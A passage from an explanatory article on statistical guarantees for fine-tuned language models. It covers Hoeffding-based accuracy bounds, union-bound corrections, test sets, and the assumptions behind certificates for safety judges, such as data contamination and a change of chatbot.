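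A sharper argument would remove the generation part of the deduction. If each of the 4,096 random prompts gets fresh noise, its average score over 64 texts is an unbiased estimate of the exact accuracy on the training set. One Hoeffding term then covers the choice of prompts and the randomness of the texts. For mathematics, this would reduce the total deduction from 10.9 to 9.8 points.

The bound may need an upward correction. Zhu and colleagues tried ten levels of rounding and kept the one with the best bound, adding four bits to the code length for the choice. Those bits account for the choice only in the prompt part of the bound. If they compared the ten versions on the same 4,096 prompts, the subsampling term needs its own union bound, which would raise it from 2.2 to 2.8 points.

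A test set would again have given a stronger guarantee. Each of the two training stages took 200 steps of 64 prompts, so together they used at most 25,600 different prompts, or 6% of the mathematics set and 1% of the database set. Nearly all the prompts in the training sets were therefore available for testing. With 4,096 unused prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gives a deduction of 1.9 points. That bound would also apply to the teachers, which were more accurate than the students.

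### What the guarantees assume

A frozen model adds no complexity penalty to the bound only if it does not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. Lamb and colleagues used public benchmarks and say they are not aware that the judges' original training data included them, but they cannot rule it out. Qwen3.5-4B may also have been pretrained on the public mathematics and programming problems. If a model's training data did include the examples, the stated confidence would no longer hold.

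The bounds also assume that future inputs come from the same source as the training examples. For a safety judge, that source includes the chatbot whose answers it checks. The BeaverTails certificates therefore cover only answers by Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, and a new chatbot or a changed system prompt requires a new calculation with labelled examples. The judges so far have at most 8 billion parameters, and neither Lamb and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues know whether such tiny updates would remain accurate in much larger models.
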